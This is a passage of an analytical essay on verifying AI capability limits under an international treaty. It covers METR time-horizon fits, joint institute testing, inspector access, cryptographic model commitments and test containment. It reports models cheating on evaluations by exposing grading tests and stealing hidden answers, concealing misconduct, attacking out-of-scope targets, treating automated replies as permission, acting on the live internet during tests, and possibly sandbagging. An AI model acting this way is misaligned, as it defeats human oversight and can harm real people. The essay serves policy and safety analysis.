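Suppose a treaty prohibits any model with a 50% time horizon of 32 hours or more, which is about four working days for a skilled person. To estimate the time horizon, METR runs the model several times on each of about 230 tasks, records successes and failures, and fits a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that has many near-duplicates.

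With a gentle slope, being below the limit is a long way from being unable to do the work. Take a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. Its predicted success rate on a 32-hour task is

1 / (1 + (32/11.3)^0.6) ≈ 35%.

So a lawful model would still be expected to complete about a third of the four-day tasks.

The success rate written into the treaty matters as much as the number of hours. The time horizon at 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With the same slope, this is about a tenth of the 50% time horizon, so a limit of 32 hours at 80% would allow models with a 50% time horizon of more than 300 hours. If negotiators agreed on "32 hours" but left the success rate to the technical annex, the people drafting the annex would largely decide how capable a permitted model could be.

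METR could not enforce either version today. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a reading near 32 hours would be an extrapolation. Longer tasks would be expensive to make. An inspectorate would have to pay for 6,000 hours of expert work to time three people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks, and for more work to replace any task that leaked.

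The fitting method can also give a model a lower score when its performance improves. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Careless failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its midpoint outward, so removing them steepens the curve and moves the midpoint back. A developer might therefore bring a model under a treaty's limit by making it more reliable on easy tasks.

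METR examined several other choices that reasonable analysts could make differently:

| Choice | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite happens to include | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| A different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours to 7); small changes for most models |
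| Correction for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its own modelling, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. A 20% correction would lower a reading of 36 hours to 29 and make an unlawful AI model lawful without any change to the AI model itself.

### When the scoring rule decides

Cheating had a much larger effect than any of these when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness,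 and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Result under a 32-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful on the estimate, but the interval crosses the limit |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unlawful on the estimate, but the interval crosses the limit |
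| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Unlawful |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It still believes, based on other evidence, that the model was not much more capable than the best models of the time, but a court or treaty council would want stronger evidence.

No way of scoring the attempts is clearly right. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the work, so scoring the attempt as a success may overstate its ability. Scoring it as a failure would understate its ability if the model could have done the work honestly but found stealing the answer easier. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, though this takes time and the model may find another loophole.

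METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so honest inspectors could disagree for that reason too. A treaty would have to set the scoring rule in advance, because each government will know which rule favours it once the results are in. The procedure for disputed findings would have to settle who may order a retest and who bears the burden of proof.

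Besides naming an ability, a workable treaty limit would have to specify the success rate, how to treat cheating, the minimum computing effort for a proper test, and whether the estimate or the top of its uncertainty interval must stay below the limit. It would also need a way to approve better harnesses and new tasks without reopening the treaty. More precise terms would make it easier to tell whether a model exceeds the limit, but they would also tie the limit more closely to a test score than to the danger itself.

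### What happened when several institutes tested together

Governments have some experience of joint testing through a network of ten members, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union but not China. In the network's first exercise, three national institutes tested the same model on the same material and got different results.

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On GSM8K, a test made up of primary-school mathematics problems, Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams shared their code and logs, reviewed the transcripts together, and found that their software read the model's answers differently and allowed it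 different amounts of text for its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The teams' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test, though no team had made a mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, the British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The American team had spent more time on its prompts and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave basic instructions. If a treaty had set the limit at 80, the model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

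Friendly governments ran these easy tests on an open model, and their experts met every week. It is encouraging that the teams explained their differences, but they could do so only because each let the others read its code and output. American and Chinese inspectors would have to show each other the same kind of material, and a government might not want a rival to study how its best testers get results out of a model.

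The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Because it tested behaviour, it is less relevant to a capability limit.

The third exercise returned to testing ability, this time in agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of institutes and public offices from eight countries and the European Commission. For the cybersecurity part, British, Australian and EU teams ran two openly released models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from a set called Cybench and 79 tasks from another set, Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts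 per task and then changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the computing budget.

Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) produced almost no extra successes. When a score stops rising as the budget grows, inspectors have some evidence that they have given the model enough tokens, though Seah and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more capable models. The set of tasks mattered far more. In one comparison, model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, so whoever chose the tasks would largely have determined the result.

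Chance also affected the scores. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. For model E the share was 49%. A rule that counts a task as solved after one success in ten attempts would give the models full credit for all of these tasks, whereas an average would give only partial credit. Signs of bugs in the test environment appeared in 40% of model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of model E's. The models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, but Seah and colleagues accept that the bugs may have led them to underestimate success.

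The third exercise cannot show whether national laboratories now agree with one another, because they divided the variations among themselves instead of all repeating the same test. Its report is also inconsistent about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed results, model E does worse at higher temperatures, but the closing list of findings attributes this to model F. This error does little harm in a study of methods, but in an inspection report it would mean accusing the wrong company.

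Another part of the exercise tested how agents respond to fraud and to requests that would leak private data, with both AI models and people as judges. For tasks in Farsi, the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 22% and 27% of cases. The Canadian team noticed that agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi because they used their tools too poorly to finish the harmful task. Inspectors can make the opposite mistake and take a model's refusal for inability.

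Laboratories have already disagreed about whether models had crossed a limit resembling one in a treaty. Bello recounts that researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for self-replication, the ability of a model to make working copies of itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. The laboratories are in the same city, so national rivalry probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

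The network has since written its first guidance on good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to make evaluations comparable and how to keep improving elicitation, and the members plan to turn next to agents. This is progress since Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science was too young to verify many important properties of a model, even if inspectors were sure they had the right model and a secure way to test it. But the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that models are improving at least as fast as the tests.

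### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a missile being weighed, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, and in principle it could underperform on purpose. Bello cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, but the misconduct METR reports raised the model's scores rather than lowering them.

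Inspectors can check whether a model did its best on a test by looking for unexplained gaps between its results on similar tasks, training it a little more to see whether its score jumps, and reading the reasoning it writes before acting. These checks work best on models that misbehave openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misconduct, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, ordinary testing before release cannot show whether such a model behaves well or hides its faults, and evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. For now, a clean result from these checks is only weak evidence that a model did its best.

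### Does a safety margin remove the need for precision?

Supporters of a ban can reply that a limit with a wide safety margin does not need an exact measurement. Inspectors would only have to tell whether a model is anywhere near the limit, not distinguish 31 hours from 33. Scher and colleagues defend their low compute ceiling on similar grounds, since nobody knows where the danger begins.

Tests can give good evidence that a model is below a prohibited level when it is well below it. They are much better at identifying weak models than at ranking strong ones. In the third joint exercise, neither model averaged more than about 11% on Cybench with any of the prompts in the comparison, and no plausible change of prompt would have made either an expert hacker. An inspectorate could clear such models quickly and save its effort for the few most capable ones.

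For the strongest models, the necessary margin is large. Suppose governments believe that the danger begins at 32 hours and require the top of the 95% interval to stay below that. METR's intervals often extend to twice the estimate, so the estimate would have to be below 16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even with cheating counted as failure, the top of the interval was 3.5 times the estimate, so the estimate would have to be below about 9 hours. The model's estimate was 11.3 hours, which would have been too high.

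A margin that also covered the disagreement about cheating would be far too wide. The highest of METR's three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, and dividing a 32-hour limit by 24 gives 80 minutes, which would have banned o3, a model from 2025. Negotiators would do better to settle the scoring rule in the treaty and use the margin for errors that no rule can remove, such as those from the limited number of tasks. The cautious rule would count cheating as success until a retest without cheating shows otherwise, which would give developers a strong reason to train models that don't cheat.

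Improvements in elicitation after the test are harder to allow for. The margin has to cover whatever capability a better harness will add to a model that has already passed, and nobody knows how much that is. A government that insists on a narrow margin is assuming that today's testers have found nearly everything the model can do.

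## What access to weights, code and facilities does a test need?

The capabilities testers find in a model depend partly on how much access its developer gives them. In early 2024 most outside testers could only send a model questions and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called this black-box access and argued that it was too little. With white-box access, testers can work directly on the weights and observe the model's internal calculations. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

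Access labels such as "grey-box" are too loose for a treaty. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from ordinary grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes fine-tuning on the tester's own data. A state that had promised grey-box access could therefore refuse to let inspectors fine-tune its model and claim, with some justification, that it was keeping its promise. A treaty would do better to list the operations that inspectors may perform.

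### Queries through an interface

The least intrusive arrangement is an interface through which inspectors send tasks and receive answers. Queries can show that a model has an ability, but they are poor evidence that it lacks one. As Casper and colleagues explain, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because such access shows how the system would behave in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with requiring deeper access for some tests, since inspectors always need to query the model but need more than queries when it scores low.

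Queries reveal little about the model, but whoever runs the servers can see the inspectors' tasks. Secret tasks sent through a company's machines might not stay secret for long. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has offered testers "zero-data retention" where needed, meaning that it does not keep their queries, but a rival government would want proof. Anyone who stole an inspector's login could also use the model until the developer cancelled the login.

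Some interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a short question correctly. A tester who asks it ten times will miss the ability about 90% of the time, but one who can see the probabilities will find it at once. The probabilities help less with long tasks, which a model can complete in many different ways. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers can use these numbers to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

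### Queries with the safeguards off

Before selling a model, companies usually train it to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Inspectors who test the model with both safeguards in place learn more about the safeguards than about the model's capabilities. A government that holds the weights can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, so inspectors enforcing a limit on capability have to test the model without either.

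UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before its public release, in a simulation with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. The model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this activity, so with them on, the institute might have recorded few attacks or none. It could not then have told whether the model was incapable of the attacks or the safeguards had stopped them.

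Nobody had asked the models to attack those targets, so the percentages reflect their inclination more than their ability. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently complete such an attack, though it seldom did. GPT-5.5 may have lacked either the ability or the inclination. Inspectors enforcing a capability limit would have to tell the model, within the simulation, to try as hard as it can.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole an evaluator's login, could use an unguarded model to help with a real cyberattack. The theft of an evaluator's login would be worse than the theft of an ordinary one, although the developer could still cut off access.

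### Visible reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide some or all of it from customers. Inspectors who can read this reasoning can more easily tell whether a model failed at a task, refused it, or did badly on purpose. OpenAI has given several testing organisations direct access to it so they could look for deliberate underperformance.

Help Net Security reports that in the September test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated message that left the decision to it. It sometimes took this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the testers had seen only the model's actions, they might have concluded that it had misunderstood the reply.

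A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to the answer, so a clean transcript is not conclusive. The reasoning also shows how the model breaks up and solves hard problems, and a competitor with enough transcripts could train its own model to imitate it. A transcript leak is harder to reverse than a stolen login, because the developer cannot recall copied text.

### Fine-tuning

A model may have abilities that no prompt brings out but that appear after a little extra training. Casper and colleagues call these abilities dormant, and inspectors can look for them if they are allowed to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning a more reliable way to estimate the upper bound of what a model can do. A treaty needs this upper bound because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them cheaply.

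Inspectors can fine-tune a model through an interface, sending in their training data without seeing the weights. The main secret this creates is the inspectors' own training data. A data set that removes one model's refusals or revives a dangerous skill might work on similar models elsewhere, so the inspectorate would have to guard its methods as carefully as the developer guards the model.

The inspectorate and the developer would also have to agree on how much extra training the inspectors may do. With enough training, inspectors could teach a harmless model a skill it never had, and the developer could fairly object that the inspectors had built the prohibited model themselves. A sensible rule would limit the extra training to what an ordinary holder of the weights could manage, for example 1% of the original compute.

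### Direct work on the weights

A model processes an input by calculating a series of intermediate values called activations. Testers who can read and alter these values can look for knowledge that the model does not express, or make it behave in ways that no prompt would produce. They can also use gradients, which measure how a small change in a number inside the model would affect its output, to search for inputs that break its safeguards. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that these techniques find more failures and find them faster. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning alone had missed.

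Inspectors don't need their own copy of the model for any of these tests. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which testers can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison of techniques, this access permits every white-box test.

The protection is imperfect. Charnock and colleagues note that a determined tester may be able to reconstruct parts of the model from its activations and gradients. The protection's strength also depends on the cryptography and hardware that enforce the restriction.

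Theft of the weights would be the worst outcome, because nobody can take back a copied file. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the model. The MIRI draft treaty allows 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so a thief could run the stolen model on unmonitored hardware.

### Checkpoints, code and data

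Inspectors can learn little from a finished model about when it acquired an ability or whether a stronger version exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught July's attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before release, and some of the gravest risks may arise then. Inspectors with access to a series of checkpoints can measure how quickly an ability is growing and estimate when the model will reach the limit.

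The training data shows whether the model was trained on the test questions and which dangerous subjects the training covered. The developer's own test results are useful because they may be higher than the inspectors'. OpenAI once gave METR a written assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but inspectors who rely on it have to take the developer's word.

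Inspectors also have to know that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart name this as one of the main difficulties of testing between states, because a government could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. They suggest checking that the code and weights in the test match those in training or deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats identifying models, data and code as much of the verification problem under any treaty rule, because inspectors have to know what to test before they can run their tests.

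Losing code and training methods may do more damage than losing weights, because a thief can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas a stolen model becomes outdated as better ones appear. A stolen method could also help a state that was cheating on the treaty reach the prohibited level sooner. Inspectors could do much of their work without the most valuable details. For example, they can track the growth of an ability from scores on successive checkpoints without learning what caused it.

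### People on site

Inspectors who work at the developer's offices can ask about things nobody wrote down, such as whether researchers have a better model in another building, and can follow up an odd answer the same afternoon. Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews relatively simple, with good precedents, but are not sure they would work, because the value of an interview depends on how well people who know of a violation can lie. Employees who fear their own government may need a lot of courage to answer truthfully.

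Conversations also disclose more than anyone planned, and a company cannot make inspectors forget what they have heard. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### How much of this should a treaty demand?

If a model scores above the limit when tested through an ordinary interface, inspectors do not need to see its weights or code. They need deeper access to models that score just below the limit, because a missed ability would change the result. A treaty could therefore grant access in stages and let a state avoid the later stages by accepting that its model is over the limit. Models far below the limit would need only the early stages.

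Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access and suggest the highest, with white-box access and comprehensive information, when a decision to deploy depends on the result. The case for that level is stronger for a treaty test, which would decide whether a model may exist at all. For models near the limit, inspectors seem to need, at a minimum, to query the model without safeguards, see its reasoning, fine-tune it, work on the weights without copying them, and have checkpoints they can tie to the actual training run. They could usually do without the full training code and most details of the model's design.

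UK AISI made the most alarming government findings of 2026 with much less access, by running models without safeguards and reading what they did. The case for working on the weights rests mainly on laboratory experiments and on the worry that future models will hide what they can do.

### What evaluators get today

Governments began to test frontier models through voluntary agreements. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. Its first published evaluation, with the British institute in November 2024, examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model did worse than human experts on biology questions, but sometimes did better with specialist software.

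According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI later found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI at first considered them useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it combined them with another weakness and took over the agent in about half of its attempts.

Testers often have to stop early. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed because of a bug.

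The larger weakness of voluntary testing is that the company decides which models the institutes see. Bello warns that the models most likely to approach superintelligence are those that companies use internally and outsiders cannot examine. Governments have also given up some ways of learning about such models. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and in 2023 China exempted unreleased systems from rules that would have covered them in an earlier draft.

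In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

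METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company, which is close to the ability that states would most want a treaty to limit. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it.

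A reader who trusts METR may accept the conclusions, but a Chinese official would have little reason to. An international inspectorate would face the same problem whenever it asked governments to accept a finding without seeing the grounds for it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is limited because a bank does not choose its examiner or decide whether to admit one.

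Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is harder to reconcile with this, because Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and the two already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

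OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They receive checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each project requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

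None of the assessors in OpenAI's new safety program can read the company's internal messages, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The first projects mostly concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They would therefore not establish whether a model was below a capability limit.

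### A legal power to demand access

The European Commission has the strongest legal power of the existing bodies discussed here. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer has complied with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

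Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk a fine of €600 million. Industry had resisted deep access while the law was being prepared. Casper and colleagues recall that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

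The Commission's power under Article 92 remains largely untried, and it does not appear to have published any evaluation under the article. The article does not mention weights, although "technical means" could be read to cover work on them. It applies to models that a developer places on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use in California. A treaty would have to cover internal models as well.

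| Arrangement | Access | Can the developer refuse? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Models before release, in some tests without safeguards | Yes | In use since 2024 |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, except customer data, legal advice and model design | Yes | In use since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Checkpoints, code, data and approved staff, depending on the project | Yes | Agreements signed in November 2026 |
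| AI Act, Article 92 | An interface or other technical means, including source code | Only at the risk of a fine | In force, apparently unused |
| MIRI draft | Checkpoints, code and supervised access to data | No | On paper |

Evaluators currently get deep access only where the company agrees, and the one legal power to compel it has rarely, if ever, been used. No government has yet given a rival state's inspectors access to an unreleased frontier model.

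### Where should the test take place?

The MIRI draft lets officials run tests at their own facilities or in monitored data centres, and each choice favours one side. If the inspectors come to the developer's site, the weights stay there. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use for on-site access, including escorts, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. But the developer controls the machines, so it could watch the inspectors' tasks, substitute a weaker model or slow the test down, and the inspectors might not be able to tell.

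Testing at the inspectorate's own laboratory would let inspectors keep their tasks secret and repeat a test whenever they liked, but every state would have to send its best model abroad. The laboratory would hold copies of the most capable models in the world, which would make it a target for intelligence services. A single break-in could leak models from several countries.

Neither side controls a neutral data centre alone, and both inspect the building and hardware before any model arrives. Baker and colleagues call these facilities trusted clusters and say states have yet to build them. They could be small, because testing a model takes far fewer chips than training it. But Scher and Thiergart describe mutually trusted computing infrastructure as a "tall order", since each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips. The country hosting the centre could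 also seize it.

For tests between the United States and China, the neutral centre seems the best long-term choice. Until it exists, inspection at the developer's site is more realistic because it requires the least from the state that owns the model. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could bring their own computers to run the harness and connect them to the developer's model by a cable that both sides have examined. That would protect most of the inspectors' software, though the tasks would still pass through the developer's machines.

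### What a serious test costs

In December 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI models without safeguards on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and published the cost of the runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the network and had expected it to resist every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

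Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialist work. Proving that a model can't do a task would cost more. It takes about 300 straight failures to show that a model's success rate is below 1%. If each took as long and cost as much as a median GPT-6 Astra run, the total would be about $129,000 and 12,800 hours of running time. Fifty copies running in parallel would finish in eleven days, which fits within the European code's 20 business days but not within the week that evaluators have often received.

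Inspectors can spend less by stopping a test once the answer is clear. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues a test where uncertainty is high and ends it where the estimate is precise enough. But AISI also expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on the Zero Energy results, so an inspectorate would have to pay to test some of those variations too.

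Staff will probably be the tighter limit. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to produce two reports, which amounts to 24 person-months of work. An inspectorate that spent that much time on each of twenty models a year would need forty full-time evaluators, plus staff to build tests, guard the weights and inspect facilities.

### Keeping the model inside the test

To find out how dangerous a model is, inspectors have to run its most dangerous version. Such tests went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations after someone misconfigured a third party's testing environment and left it connected to the open internet.

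Government testers made a similar mistake. Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI did 122 runs of two hacking exercises. In ten of them, about 8%, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, with 19 instances in all, some directed at real people. The institute's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, says that these actions failed and caused no known harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest, both in configurations the companies do not sell.

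The institute is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. A model that is tested in simulated networks might reasonably mistake a real one for another simulation, and instructions alone will not keep it within the test's scope. In the September test, UK AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

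The institute has since changed the security of its evaluations, and it ran every Zero Energy test with the internet off. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error still gave the models more access to the simulated network than the researchers had intended. This time the error affected only the difficulty of the test. It happened even though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's design, so an inspectorate should expect to make such errors too, and build its facilities so that no single mistake can let a model out.

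A model disconnected from the internet may fail at a task it could have completed with a search engine, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. Inspectors can supply a stored copy of the reference material that people would use, but this takes more preparation.

Isolation serves both secrecy and safety, because cutting a data centre's outside connections makes it harder for a thief to take the weights and for the model to reach anyone else's computer. Remote testing lacks this benefit. If inspectors in Vienna query a model that runs in California, its agent acts through tools on the inspectors' own machines, and they have to contain it there.

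A treaty would also have to assign responsibility for accidents in advance. If a model escaped while inspectors were running it without safeguards, the developer would say it had never intended to use the model that way, and any country whose systems were damaged would want compensation. States would probably insist that the inspectorate have insurance or a compensation fund, and that a host-country representative on site be able to shut the test down. A government could use that power to end a test that was going badly for its model, so the treaty should require inspectors to repeat any test the host interrupts.

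## Can inspectors test a model without being able to copy it?

A state will let rivals run its best model only if it is confident that they cannot copy the weights. The inspectors need to know that they tested the declared model and not a weaker substitute. They also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer who sees the questions can train its next model to fail them. Both sides need a result that the other cannot forge.

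Cryptography works well for verifying which model is being tested. Maintaining secrecy and preventing forgery are harder, because they depend on whose hardware runs the test and who has access to it.

### Fixing the identity of a model

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A state that registers the hash of its model's weights can therefore commit to a specific model without showing the weights to anyone.

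Cryptographers call this kind of registration a commitment. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) say it must be binding, so that the state cannot later present a different model as the one it registered, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents. A bare hash is slightly weak at hiding, since anyone with a stolen copy could hash it and confirm that it was the registered model. Adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

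A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but it does not show how the developer trained the model, what the model can do, or whether a better one exists. To connect the hash to the declared training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the training and comparing the resulting weights with those the state submitted.

Even one further training step on one example changes the hash. So does quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. The hash doesn't show how important a change was, because it differs just as completely after a trivial correction as after training that makes a chatbot skilled at hacking. A treaty that relies on hashes would therefore need a new declaration for every changed version, and Scher and Thiergart note that developers often alter a model between outside testing and release.

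Inspectors could hardly retest every version of a model in full. Scher and Thiergart describe secure audit trails that could show when one model was made by slightly changing another. Researchers have also begun to prove individual training steps cryptographically. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does this for a common kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Proving one step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took under four seconds. If every step took as long as the slowest of these, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. But a little training can add a lot of ability, so inspectors should use a new model's closeness to a tested one only to decide how soon to retest it.

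The state must also register the model before learning anything about the test questions. Luck and colleagues show that a developer who knows the test data in advance can build a model that passes an audit and behaves very differently afterwards, even when the cryptography works. They conclude that secure audits need fresh test data each time, which would add to the inspectorate's costs.

### One protected test, step by step

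A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code and hides the data from the machine's operator. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe a working audit they built using one. A treaty version might test a declared model on 200 secret tasks as follows.

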